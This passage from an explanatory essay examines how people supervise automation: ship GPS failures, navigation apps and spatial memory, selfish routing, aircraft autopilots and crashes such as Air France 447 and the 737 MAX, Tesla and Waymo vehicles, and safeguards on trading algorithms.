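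The officers also explained away what they saw. The chief officer picked up a buoy on the radar roughly when he expected to and assumed it marked the entrance to the shipping lane, but it was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the captain he had, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts had reported red lights by then, and they later reported blue and white water straight ahead, but the second officer did nothing about either report.

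This was an expensive case of automation bias, but the officers were not solely at fault. The NTSB also blamed poor training and the design of the equipment. The GPS had worked well for more than three years, and earlier interruptions had made the map jump and usually set off the alarm, so the crew had learned to assume that no alarm meant no problem. The autopilot's manual warned that a navigator might lose interest in watching a faultless system, and proposed automating the supervision too. The crew already relied on an automatic alarm for much of the supervision, and it failed.

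### Interference with satellite signals

The loose cable affected only one ship, but interference with satellite signals can affect every receiver in range. That makes it a shared fault, like the faulty benefits program described earlier. Jamming means transmitting noise on the frequencies that satellites use. A modest transmitter can drown out the satellites' signals because they are very weak by the time they reach the ground. Spoofing means transmitting false signals that imitate the real ones, so that the receiver calculates a wrong position.

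Jamming is usually easier to notice than spoofing because the position disappears or the receiver reports a fault, though the Royal Majesty case shows that people can miss a small message on a display. Spoofing can leave the screen looking normal. It could also affect drivers outside the spoofed area, since apps estimate traffic partly from phones' locations, and a thousand phones reporting the wrong road might look like a traffic jam.

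A second GPS app or a second receiver on the same mast doesn't protect against either. A useful check needs a different source of information, such as radar, motion sensors or a road sign. Drivers are fairly safe here because they can look out of the window and stop. A ship's crew at night or a pilot in cloud has far less information to check against.

### Whether people forget how to find their way

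Looking out of the window helps only if people can still navigate by what they see. *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (Dahmani and Bohbot, 2020) is the best-known evidence that they are losing this ability. The researchers estimated the lifetime hours of GPS use of 50 regular drivers in Montreal, aged 19 to 35, then tested them in two virtual mazes surrounded by landmarks such as mountains and trees. In one maze, the drivers learned which paths led to hidden objects. The researchers then changed which paths appeared together, so that drivers who had memorized turns such as "go left at the pyramids" would go wrong, unless they also knew where the paths lay among the landmarks.

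Drivers with more GPS experience did worse on the first of these tests (a correlation of −0.22, where −1 is a perfect negative relationship and 0 is none). They also noticed fewer landmarks in the other maze (−0.26) and drew poorer maps of it (−0.22). These relationships are weak, since a correlation of −0.22 means that GPS experience accounts for about 5% of the variation in scores.

About three years later, 13 of the drivers came back. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime had declined more at map drawing (−0.52) and on the second changed-path test (−0.68). With so few people, the estimates are very rough, and the interval around the larger one runs from −0.91 to −0.10. The researchers hadn't planned the follow-up, and they report 55 correlations, of which 16 were statistically significant. All 16 linked more GPS use to greater decline. That is more than chance would normally produce,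 though many of the measures overlap.

It is less clear that GPS caused the decline. People who navigate badly have good reason to use GPS more, and *How is GPS used?* recounts that those who depend on it tend to be more anxious about finding their way. Dahmani and Bohbot reply that heavy users weren't compensating for a weakness, because they didn't rate their own sense of direction as worse. But in the same study, these self-ratings had no significant relationship with performance in one maze, and people who rated themselves highly did *worse* on part of the other. The ratings therefore can't rule out that poor navigation came before heavy GPS use.

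Later work mostly weakens the claim. Miola, Muffato and colleagues, in *GPS use and navigation ability* (2024), reviewed 23 studies and pooled the results of 18. GPS use was associated with slightly poorer knowledge of the surroundings (−0.18) and a poorer self-rated sense of direction (−0.25), but had no clear relationship with success at finding one's way. They judged 69% of the studies to have a moderate or high risk of bias. Among the studies of environmental knowledge, all those that asked people about their habits found a negative relationship. Of the six that gave people a GPS device, two found better results, two found worse and two found no difference. If the devices substantially harmed learning, the experiments should agree more, although a short experiment can't detect harm that takes years to develop.

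In *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers*, Morrissey, Jeffs and colleagues (2025) studied 895 British drivers with an average age of 71. They found no link between how often people used GPS and their scores on tests of orientation and memory, though frequent users rated their own orientation as worse. People who used GPS at all drove about 6,900 miles a year, compared with 5,500 for those who didn't. GPS may make less confident drivers more willing to go out, or people who drive a lot may be more likely to get it.

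Two studies from 2026 avoid some of the problems with asking people about their habits. Stieger, Volsa and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Cognition in the Field*, used phone records of the time that 217 Canadians and Australians spent on Google Maps over two weeks. Time on the app was not significantly related to their self-rated sense of direction or their ability to rotate shapes mentally. But two weeks is a small sample of a person's habits, and neither measure tests whether someone can learn a new place.

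In *Evaluating route preview as an alternative to turn-by-turn navigation in pedestrian mobility*, Savino, de Bellis and colleagues (2026) had 195 people at an Australian university walk to a destination with either step-by-step directions or just a line on a map. The groups didn't differ significantly in wrong turns, glances at the phone or ability to draw the route afterwards. This counts against the idea that spoken directions stop people learning, at least on a single walk. It also suggests that pedestrians can do more of the navigating themselves without doing much worse. In a separate survey, 44% said they already preferred the plain map.

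Navigation apps plausibly have a small effect on how well people learn their surroundings, but the evidence of lasting decline depends heavily on data from 13 people. Pilots' loss of flying skill is a more serious worry because they may have only seconds to take over, whereas a lost driver can pull over and ask for directions.

### When good routes add up to a bad result

Navigation apps can do harm even when every route is correct, because each driver slows down the others. In *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, Roughgarden and Tardos (2001) study networks in which each user takes the fastest path, given the congestion everyone else causes.

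Suppose 1,000 people drive to the same town every morning. A wide road always takes 60 minutes. A narrow road takes 60 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers who use it, so it takes 30 minutes with 500 drivers and 60 with all 1,000. The narrow road is never slower than the wide one, so everybody takes it and spends 60 minutes. If half took the wide road instead, they would still spend 60 minutes, but the other half would spend 30, for an average of 45. Selfish choices therefore make the average journey a third longer than it needs to be.

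Roughgarden and Tardos proved that it can't get worse than this on any road network, as long as each road's travel time rises linearly with its traffic. Christodoulou, Mehlhorn and Pyrga (2012), in *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms*, point out that two parallel roads are enough to reach the limit.

The 4/3 bound has a short proof. Let *f* be the selfish traffic on a road, *g* the traffic under the best possible plan, and *af* + *b* the travel time. With selfish traffic, nobody can save time by switching routes. So if travel times stayed at their selfish values, moving everyone to the best plan would save nothing, and the selfish total is at most the sum of *g*(*af* + *b*) over all roads. That sum exceeds the best plan's total by the sum of *ag*(*f* − *g*). Since *g*(*f* − *g*) is never more than *f*²/4, this excess is at most a quarter of the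 selfish total. The best plan's total is therefore at least three quarters of the selfish total, so the selfish total is at most 4/3 of the best.

Real roads flow well until they are nearly full and then slow sharply, so travel time does not rise linearly with traffic. If the narrow road's travel time rises with the fourth power of its traffic, the best plan averages about 28 minutes, while drivers who each choose their own fastest route still average 60, a ratio of about 2.15. The ratio has no upper limit as the curve gets steeper, so the 4/3 figure shouldn't reassure anyone about actual traffic.

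Drivers chose routes selfishly long before they had apps, but an app can lengthen the average trip by giving them better information. If only 500 of the drivers knew about the narrow road, the average would be 45 minutes. An app that showed the road to the other 500 would give each of them sound advice, but the average would rise to 60 minutes.

A planner can prevent this by adding delays. Suppose a traffic light delays everyone on the narrow road by half an hour whenever more than 500 drivers use it. Nobody wants to be the 501st, so the traffic divides evenly and nobody has to wait. Christodoulou and colleagues show that similar delays, if well chosen, can lower the worst ratio for two roads from 4/3 to about 1.19. The ratio stays above 1 because the planner has to set the delays before knowing how many people will drive. An app company could also divide the traffic by sending half of its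 users along the slow road, but it would then no longer be pursuing the goal those users set.

The calculation also counts only the drivers' time. Every Easter, holiday traffic blocks the A13 motorway near San Bernardino in Switzerland, and the SNSF reports that navigation systems send cars through the surrounding villages until the residents can't get through. Without traffic counts, it is hard to tell how many of those cars would have left the motorway anyway. Whatever the number, villagers stuck behind the cars can't avoid the village traffic by ignoring the app, as a driver can.

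## Autopilots in aircraft and cars, and the people who supervise them

Airline passengers can't ignore an autopilot the way a driver can ignore a navigation app, and a bad enough mistake will kill all of them. Most people still accept autopilots, and have fairly good reasons to, even though steering an aircraft looks like a poor task to delegate when judged by the worst that can happen.

### Why people trust a system that can kill

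An autopilot's job is narrow, and a pilot who looks at the instruments can tell within seconds whether it is following the selected path. Most of its errors are also easy to correct, because an airliner at 35,000 feet is usually minutes away from hitting anything. Pilots have much less time close to the runway, so regulators set stricter requirements for the equipment. According to The Air Current, an aviation news service, airliners that land themselves in very poor visibility need double or triple sets of autopilots, radar altimeters and navigation equipment, and can land this way only at suitably equipped airports.

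An airliner's maker must also show that each kind of fault that could destroy the aircraft will occur, on average, no more than once per billion flight hours. When regulators set this target, serious accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. To do no worse, a new design's systems together could cause at most one such accident per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an airliner has about 100 kinds of fault that could destroy it and divided this limit equally among them, so each was limited to one per billion hours.

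A billion hours is more than 100,000 years, so nobody can check this failure rate by flying. Manufacturers calculate it instead, and rely on backups to meet the target. If a flight computer fails once in 100,000 hours, and a second fails independently at the same rate, the chance of losing both in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion, well within the target. But if just 1% of failures affect both computers at once, the chance rises to about 1 in 10 million, 100 times too high.

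People supply the rest of the protection in aviation, and drivers have no comparable support. Airlines train their crews, test them regularly in simulators, and put two pilots in the cockpit so that each can catch the other's mistakes. Crews, airlines and manufacturers also report faults and near misses, so a problem on one aircraft can lead to a repair on all of them.

### How pilots hand over control and take it back

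After a pilot switches on an autopilot mode and confirms it on the display, the crew has to keep watch. In an airliner, one pilot is responsible for flying, even while the autopilot steers, and the other monitors. Both should know what the aircraft ought to do next, so they notice if it does something else.

A pilot can disconnect the autopilot with a button. It also disconnects automatically, with an alarm, in conditions its designers didn't trust it to handle. For example, if the speed sensors disagree, the computers may be unable to determine which is right, and the pilots have to take over when they can't easily determine it either.

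Whoever takes over should say so aloud, so that both pilots know who is flying. The crew should then stabilize the aircraft before looking for the cause of the problem. BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) describes Airbus's procedure for unreliable airspeed, which follows this order. If the fault endangers the flight, the crew first stabilizes the aircraft with memorized steps. The pilots then make sure the automatic systems are off, set the nose angle and engine power from a table, and look for the faulty sensor last. This works because an aircraft with the right nose angle and power will stay at a safe speed even if no instrument shows it.

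### Bainbridge's argument

All of this assumes that a person who has watched a machine for hours can suddenly do its job. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argued that this assumption is usually wrong. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from cockpits.

Bainbridge wrote that designers often automate a job because they think people are unreliable, but leave people the tasks they can't work out how to automate. Those tasks are typically watching the machine and taking over if it fails. Taking over requires more skill than usual, since something has probably gone wrong, but skills fade without use. It also requires up-to-date knowledge of what the system is doing, which takes time to acquire. She noted that people who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who has to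 act in ten seconds doesn't have time for that.

Watching is no easier, because people can pay close visual attention to something that hardly ever changes for only about half an hour, according to Bainbridge, who cited laboratory research from 1950. An alarm can alert the supervisor to a problem, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails, which was the trouble on the *Royal Majesty*. The machine may also process more information, and faster, than any person could. The supervisor then can't check its decisions one by one and can only judge whether the results look acceptable, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

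The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. She suggested having operators run the system by hand for part of each shift or practice in a simulator, and designing machines so that their failures are obvious. She thought that any response needed within a few seconds of a failure should be automatic, and that nobody should build the system if this is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

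### Testing the argument on pilots

Bainbridge's short paper argues its case without an experiment, but psychologists have since tested parts of the argument. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students do a simplified flying task and gave some of them an automatic aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Students with the aid responded correctly to 59% of the events it failed to report, compared with 97% for students without it.

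Professional pilots show automation bias too. In an earlier simulator experiment by Mosier's group, an automatic system falsely reported an engine fire, and every pilot who got the warning shut the engine down, although the other engine instruments looked normal. Their choice wasn't foolish, though, since losing one engine is much less dangerous than ignoring a real fire.

The best test of whether pilots' skills fade comes from Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. They put 16 airline pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and took away parts of the automation.

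The pilots' hand-flying held up fairly well, although only two of the 16 ever practised with all the automatic aids off. When they flew the arrival by hand, they strayed more than 300 feet from 10% of their assigned altitudes, compared with 2% when the autopilot flew. They almost never left their course. Surprisingly, they did worst with partial help. When they had to abandon a landing and climb away, they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds while following the flight director's cues, but only 2 of 32 without them.

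The pilots did much worse at keeping track of the flight. Without the flight management computer, which normally follows the route for them, only one of the 16 got through an arrival, approach and abandoned landing without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the landing, and three descended below the minimum altitude. They could still tune the older navigation radios, but they had more trouble working out where they were and what came next.

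Casner and colleagues also gave each pilot three instrument faults, having secretly turned off the system that announces them.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Found the cause | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow altimeter | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 left their assigned altitude |
| Wrong heading indicator | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 | 6 left their assigned heading |
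| All airspeed readings wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

Almost all the pilots noticed almost all the faults, so ordinary inattention wasn't the problem. But after noticing a fault, they often kept following the faulty instrument. In the airspeed test, half of them set off the stall warning at least four times.

About every two minutes, the researchers asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Pilots reported thoughts unrelated to the flight 20% of the time when the computer handled navigation and 5% when it didn't. Those whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). With 16 pilots, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. The correlation also doesn't show that daydreaming wore down their skills, because people who are worse at navigating might also be more easily distracted.

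Casner and colleagues' results support Bainbridge on reasoning, but less on hand-flying, since the pilots' hand-flying skills were rusty rather than lost. The half-hour limit on attention also looks too strict, since these pilots mostly kept their minds on the flight, although being questioned every two minutes probably helped. The study has no comparison group of pilots who had never relied on automation, so some of the errors may be unrelated to it. The copilot had also agreed not to offer advice, and a copilot on a normal flight would have caught some of the mistakes.

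### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. France's accident investigator, the BEA, reconstructed the flight from recorders that searchers found almost two years later.

The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots to fly through turbulence at night. At ten past two, ice crystals probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The aircraft had three separate sources of airspeed, but the ice affected all of them, and backups can't protect against a fault they share. One displayed speed fell from about 275 knots to 60. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode with less protection against stalling.

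One copilot said he had the controls and pulled the nose up sharply. The other noticed that they had lost the speed readings and told him several times to descend. About a minute after the autopilot disconnected, all three speed displays were correct again, and the original fault was over. By then the aircraft had climbed about 3,000 feet, lost a lot of speed and begun to stall.

The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. The pilot flying added power and kept raising the nose, when he needed to lower it. The warning then stopped, even as the stall got worse, because the system discards the readings behind the warning whenever the measured speed is below 60 knots. When he lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. The aircraft hit the water 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

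This fits Bainbridge's account closely. The pilots had to take over suddenly, with something already wrong, and they never understood what it was. They had no training in flying by hand at high altitude. But other crews had managed similar takeovers. The BEA compared 17 similar losses of airspeed readings and found that crews rarely used the official procedure and often thought the stall warning was a mistake. They survived anyway, some by controlling the nose angle and power first.

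Those events also show how incident reporting can fail. Engineers had rated the loss of airspeed readings as a "major" failure, which is less serious than a catastrophic one, because they assumed pilots would stabilize the aircraft and quickly diagnose the fault. Crews had repeatedly not followed the procedure, but nobody had corrected the assumption in response. Airbus and Air France had decided to fit a different model of probe, and the airline modified its first aircraft on 30 May 2009, two days before the crash. The European regulator had reviewed the icing incidents and decided not to make the change compulsory.

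In May 2026, a Paris appeals court blamed the companies rather than the pilots, convicting Airbus and Air France of corporate manslaughter and reversing a 2023 acquittal. AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026) quotes the court as finding the companies "solely and entirely responsible". Prosecutors had pointed to poor training and the failure to follow up earlier sensor faults, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026). Both companies said they would appeal, and Airbus (2026) objects that investigating judges had dismissed the case in 2019.

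The training and the ignored incidents do suggest that this was more than mistakes by two pilots on one night. "Entirely" seems too strong, though, given what the recorders show about the controls. The court fined each company the maximum of €225,000, which Insurance Journal puts at a few minutes of revenue.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Air France 447 crashed after its automation gave up control. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, crashed after their automation kept taking control when it should have stopped. Those two crashes killed 346 people.

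The system responsible, MCAS, was not part of the autopilot. It worked while pilots flew by hand, and pushed the nose down if the aircraft seemed close to stalling, partly to make the MAX handle like older 737s. The aircraft had two sensors measuring the angle at which the wings met the air, but MCAS used only one at a time. When that sensor was wrong, MCAS pushed the nose down, and did so again a few seconds after the pilots corrected it.

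Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. It assumed that a crew would recognize the symptoms as a more familiar fault, in which the tail's stabilizer moves by itself, and would respond as usual by cutting power to the stabilizer. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew flying the same aircraft with the same fault did cut the power, with the help of an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, and landed safely. The next crew kept trying to counter MCAS until they lost control.

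After that crash, Boeing told airlines that pilots should cut power to the stabilizer's motor if it wrongly pushed the nose down. The Ethiopian crew did so, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't turn the stabilizer's backup wheel by hand. They apparently switched the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

These pilots already knew that something was forcing the nose down, so paying more attention would have done little to help them. They needed a system that compared both sensors, and the Lion Air crew also needed to know that the system existed. Boeing's redesigned system compares the sensors, activates only once per event and can't overpower the pilot.

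In both cases, the safety analysis assumed that pilots would handle the failure. For that reason, engineers rated the loss of airspeed readings on the Airbus as less than catastrophic, and Boeing did the same for a false activation of MCAS. The one-in-a-billion target applies only to catastrophic failures, so Boeing's optimistic assumption allowed MCAS to rely on a single sensor. Assumptions about pilots are probably the weakest part of aviation's safety calculations, because engineers can measure how often a sensor fails but often have to guess how a surprised pilot will react.

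### Whether one pilot is enough

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA, commissioned a study of whether this could be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, drew on interviews, a large survey and two simulator experiments, and concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate this. They named five gaps:

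- Incapacitation. In one simulation study, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice that a colleague was incapacitated. Sensors aren't yet as good, especially when the problem is partial or subtle.
- Fatigue and drowsiness. Cabin crew could look in on the lone pilot, but they can't watch constantly and might come too late.
- Sleep inertia. People can be groggy for up to 35 minutes after waking. After a sudden loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, a sleeping pilot would have 15 to 30 seconds to wake up, understand and put on a mask.
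- Cross-checking. A lone pilot has nobody to catch mistakes. In one simulated flight, the pilot chose the wrong airport to divert to, and corrected this only when the other pilot returned.
- Physical needs. Healthy pilots go a little over two hours between toilet breaks, and the simulated periods alone lasted two and a half.

A finding that safety was "not demonstrated" leaves open whether the proposed change is dangerous. The manufacturers hadn't shared details of all the equipment they planned to add, so Rutten and colleagues couldn't judge whether it would help. One of the experiments found no effect of sleep inertia on how well crews handled an emergency, though few pilots took part and the resting pilot was already awake when it began. Still, the manufacturers want to remove a safeguard, so it is reasonable to expect them to show that doing so is safe.

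Older accident data suggest that having a second pilot makes flights much safer. A companion study, *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025), cites US records from 1980 to 1989. Airline pilots became incapacitated on 51 scheduled flights, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft every time. Charter and similar flights had 32 cases and 32 deaths, and all the deaths were on flights with a single pilot. These were different aircraft with much less automation, so the comparison exaggerates what a second pilot would add today.

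Complete incapacitation is also very rare, at about 0.45 cases per 10 million flight hours. In a survey for the same project, pilots reported noticing a subtler impairment in a colleague about twice per 1,000 hours, more than 40,000 times as often. The survey didn't define this impairment, and many of the cases were probably ordinary tiredness. Even so, it suggests that the second pilot is most useful for catching small lapses, which are also what sensors are worst at detecting.

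EASA now wants manufacturers to develop a "smart cockpit" that would reduce the crew's workload and monitor their alertness, and to prove its value first on flights with two pilots. This sensibly keeps the choice open, because a second pilot will still be there if the equipment misses things.

### An automatic landing with two conscious pilots

In an emergency, Garmin's Autoland takes over a small aircraft completely. It selects an airport, radios air traffic control, lands and shuts down the engines. A passenger can start it with a button, and it can also start automatically.

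Garmin's Autoland made its first real emergency landing on 20 December 2025. King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* gives the operator's account. A Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The pilots put on oxygen masks. Autoland started automatically, announced "pilot incapacitation" over the radio, and flew to an airport near Denver. Both pilots were conscious but let it continue. They were in cloud, over mountains and in icing conditions, and they didn't know why the cabin had lost pressure.

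The landing went well, but Garmin hadn't designed the system for this. The Air Current reports that regulators let Garmin meet a lower standard of reliability than they require of automatic landing systems on airliners, because they assumed that the pilots would be unable to fly. To see why that assumption matters, suppose, using invented numbers, that Autoland would crash in 1 landing out of 100. If nobody on board can fly, almost every flight would otherwise crash, so Autoland saves about 99 out of 100. But if two healthy pilots would crash in only 1 such emergency out of 1,000, letting Autoland land makes a crash ten times as likely. Autoland is equally reliable in both cases, so whether to delegate also depends on who would otherwise do the job, and how well.

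The design also made it harder for the pilots to supervise Autoland. They could apparently talk only on the emergency radio frequency unless they cancelled it, and they couldn't take over some tasks while leaving it the rest. The aircraft's manual didn't mention that Autoland can't abandon a landing and go round for another try, which a pilot would have needed to know if the approach was going badly.

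The FAA said it was investigating but doesn't appear to have published any findings. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports that by October 2026 more than 2,500 aircraft had the system and this was still its only recorded emergency landing. One success is encouraging but is very weak evidence of reliability, since a system that failed half the time would also have an even chance of passing its first test. Garmin's flight tests provide better evidence.

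### Cars and their untrained supervisors

Unlike pilots, drivers supervise automation with no special training, no colleague to check on them, and very little time to react. At 70 miles per hour, a car covers about 500 feet in five seconds. The crew of Air France 447 had more than four minutes to regain control of their plane and still crashed.

Tesla's Autopilot steers within a lane and controls the car's speed, but the driver must watch the road and remain ready to take over. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation in 2021 after Teslas using Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles. By the time it closed the case in April 2024, it had analysed 467 crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. In 59 crashes the hazard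 had been visible for five seconds or more, and in 19 of those it had been visible for at least ten. NHTSA found that foreseeable driver misuse had apparently played a part in at least 13 fatal crashes.

These numbers show that many drivers weren't supervising Autopilot. NHTSA concluded that Tesla's system did too little to keep drivers engaged, given how much it let them do. The numbers don't show whether Autopilot made driving more dangerous overall, because they leave out the trips on which it prevented a crash or nothing happened.

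In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States, to make drivers pay more attention. A software update gave drivers more warnings and restricted those who ignored them. The following April, NHTSA opened a second investigation, to determine whether the recall had worked. Cars with the update had crashed, and drivers could opt out of part of it. In October 2025 the agency also began investigating Tesla's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), in about 2.9 million cars, after reports that cars using it had driven through red lights and into the wrong lanes.

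Courts are also dividing the blame. In August 2025, a Florida jury held a driver two-thirds responsible and Tesla one-third responsible for a 2019 crash that killed a pedestrian. The driver was using Autopilot and had been reaching for his phone. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million. If the award survives Tesla's appeals, it will be a far stronger incentive than the fine in Paris.

When safety depends on a driver's attention, better software can make a car more dangerous, because drivers pay less attention when errors are rare. Suppose a car makes a dangerous error every 1,000 miles, and the driver, expecting this, misses only 1 error in 1,000. One error per million miles then goes uncorrected. If the manufacturer reduces the errors to one every 10,000 miles, but the driver relaxes and misses 1 in 50, two errors per million miles go uncorrected, which makes the improved car twice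 as dangerous. If the manufacturer reduces the errors further, to one per million miles, the car is as safe as it was at the start, even with nobody watching.

The numbers are made up, and nobody has shown that real cars got more dangerous in this way. But if people pay less attention as a car becomes more reliable, a car that can almost drive itself may be the most dangerous kind to supervise.

### Removing the driver

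Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. Staff can advise a car remotely in ambiguous situations, but nobody watches each car, ready to brake.

Waymo's safety record so far is very good. Its researchers compared its first 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. They found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes and 92% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian. In the company's later figures, covering 127 million miles up to September 2025, the reduction in serious-injury crashes was about 90%.

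Waymo did these comparisons itself, and the result depends on how well it estimated the human crash rate, since people don't report every minor crash. Serious crashes are less likely to go unreported, and the difference is too large for underreporting to explain all of it. The figures up to September 2025 can't show much about deaths, though. About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, so 127 million miles of ordinary driving would lead to only one or two deaths on average.

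Waymo's cars have more sensors than Tesla's and drive only in areas that Waymo has mapped and tested, so it would be a mistake to conclude that they are safer because nobody supervises them. Their record does show that a car can be safe without a human watching the road if it is good enough and its scope is limited enough, which undermines the idea that a human supervisor is always a safeguard.

Anna Dietrich, an aviation consultant quoted in The Air Current, makes a similar case. She says it is generally safer to automate every part of a function, because this removes the chances for miscommunication between people and machines. In aircraft engines, a computer already controls the fuel flow, and nobody expects a pilot to check its decisions. Dietrich adds that only people and organizations can be accountable for the outcome. With a driverless taxi, that mostly means the company that built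 and runs it, which seems fairer than blaming a passenger or a distracted driver.

The single-pilot proposal removes one of the two pilots but leaves a job that still requires a human. The remaining pilot has to watch for longer, with less help, and then take over when the machine meets something it can't handle. If a designer can't remove the need for a takeover, the evidence from cockpits favours keeping the second pilot and giving both pilots more practice at diagnosing faults. If a takeover would have to happen within a few seconds, as it often does in a car, extra warnings help little. The designer should either make the machine able to cope by itself or limit it to assisting a driver who is still driving.

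Aircraft are harder to operate without supervision than cars because they can't stop in midair. Bainbridge distinguished between processes that an operator can shut down cheaply and those that someone has to stabilize first, such as an aircraft in flight. A driverless car in trouble can usually pull over, so many problems that could have caused a crash cause only a delay.

Even stopping can cause harm when many cars do it at once. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars can treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go, and the requests came in faster than the staff could answer them. Each car's decision to wait at a junction was cautious and easy to reverse, but together the waiting cars blocked traffic until Waymo suspended the service.

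## Trading algorithms, their limits and their emergency stops

A trading program is easier to switch off than an autopilot because stopping it doesn't endanger an aircraft, but it is hard to switch off soon enough. When Knight Capital's program malfunctioned in 2012, it completed more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. A person approving each trade in ten seconds would have needed 15 months of nonstop work.

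Nobody approves each order, then. Six safeguards replace approval:

| Safeguard | When it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Before release | Misses conditions that nobody thought to test |
| Price and size limits | Before each order leaves the firm | Useless if set too high |
| Live monitoring | During trading | Somebody has to notice and react |
| Kill switch | Once somebody or something triggers it | Doesn't reverse completed trades |
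| Exchange pause | When prices move too far | The damage has already begun |
| Cancelling trades | Afterwards | Covers only extreme prices |

### The rules and their thresholds

In the United States, the main rule for firms is Rule 15c3-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010. As published in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), the rule requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to reject any order that would take a customer or the firm itself over a preset credit or capital limit. The broker must also reject orders that have an unreasonable price or size or appear to be duplicates. It must control these checks itself and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

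The rule sets no numerical limits, so each firm picks its own. This makes sense because a routine order for a large bank could bankrupt a small one, but it also means a firm can choose limits too high to stop anything. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, lists unreasonable capital thresholds among firms' failings and recommends making sure that temporary changes to a limit are reversed.

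European firms follow a technical standard, RTS 6, which is part of MiFID, the EU's main financial markets law. Britain kept the standard after leaving the EU. Firms must test their algorithms with the exchange's systems and cap the price, value and volume of orders and the number of messages they send. They must also monitor trading live, with alerts within five seconds of a problem. Article 12 requires a kill switch that lets a firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange it uses. The firm must also know which algorithm, trader or client each order came from.

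Article 12 doesn't specify how large a loss must be before a firm has to use the switch, so somebody still has to decide when losses are bad enough. The switch works only on orders that haven't gone through, so anything the firm has already bought by mistake stays on its books.

Exchanges have much more exact rules. In the US, the "limit up-limit down" system stops a share from trading too far from its recent price, which Cboe's *Limit Up/Down FAQ* defines as the average price of eligible trades over the past five minutes. Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020) describes separate circuit breakers that halt the whole market when the S&P 500 index falls far enough below the previous day's close.

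| What happens | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a large company, over $3 | 5% from recent price | No trades beyond the limit; a five-minute pause if the price is stuck there for 15 seconds |
| Other share over $3 | 10% | Same |
| Share from $0.75 to $3 | 20% | Same |
| Share under $0.75 | 75% or $0.15, whichever is less | Same |
| Whole market falls | 7%, then 13% | 15-minute halt each time, but none after 3:25 p.m. |
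| Whole market falls | 20% | Trading ends for the day |

A large company's share with a recent price of $25 can trade only between $23.75 and $26.25. For many shares, the limits are wider in the last 25 minutes of the trading day.

These limits restrict how fast a share can fall, but not how far. Because the recent price keeps updating, a share that fell steadily by 4% every five minutes would lose 39% of its value in an hour without reaching its 5% limit. Allowing such a fall is sensible if the company really is in trouble, but an exchange can't tell a shocking but correct price from a mistaken one, so a slow error can also pass without triggering the limit.

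### The flash crash of 2010

Most of the exchange rules above took their present form because of the crash on 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, reconstructed the day in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

At 2:32 p.m., with markets already nervous about Greek government debt, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion. It used an execution algorithm, which splits a large order into small ones, and set it to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time. The sale took 20 minutes. In a similar earlier sale, the company had used manual trading and algorithms that took price and time into account, and the first 75,000 contracts took more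 than five hours to sell.

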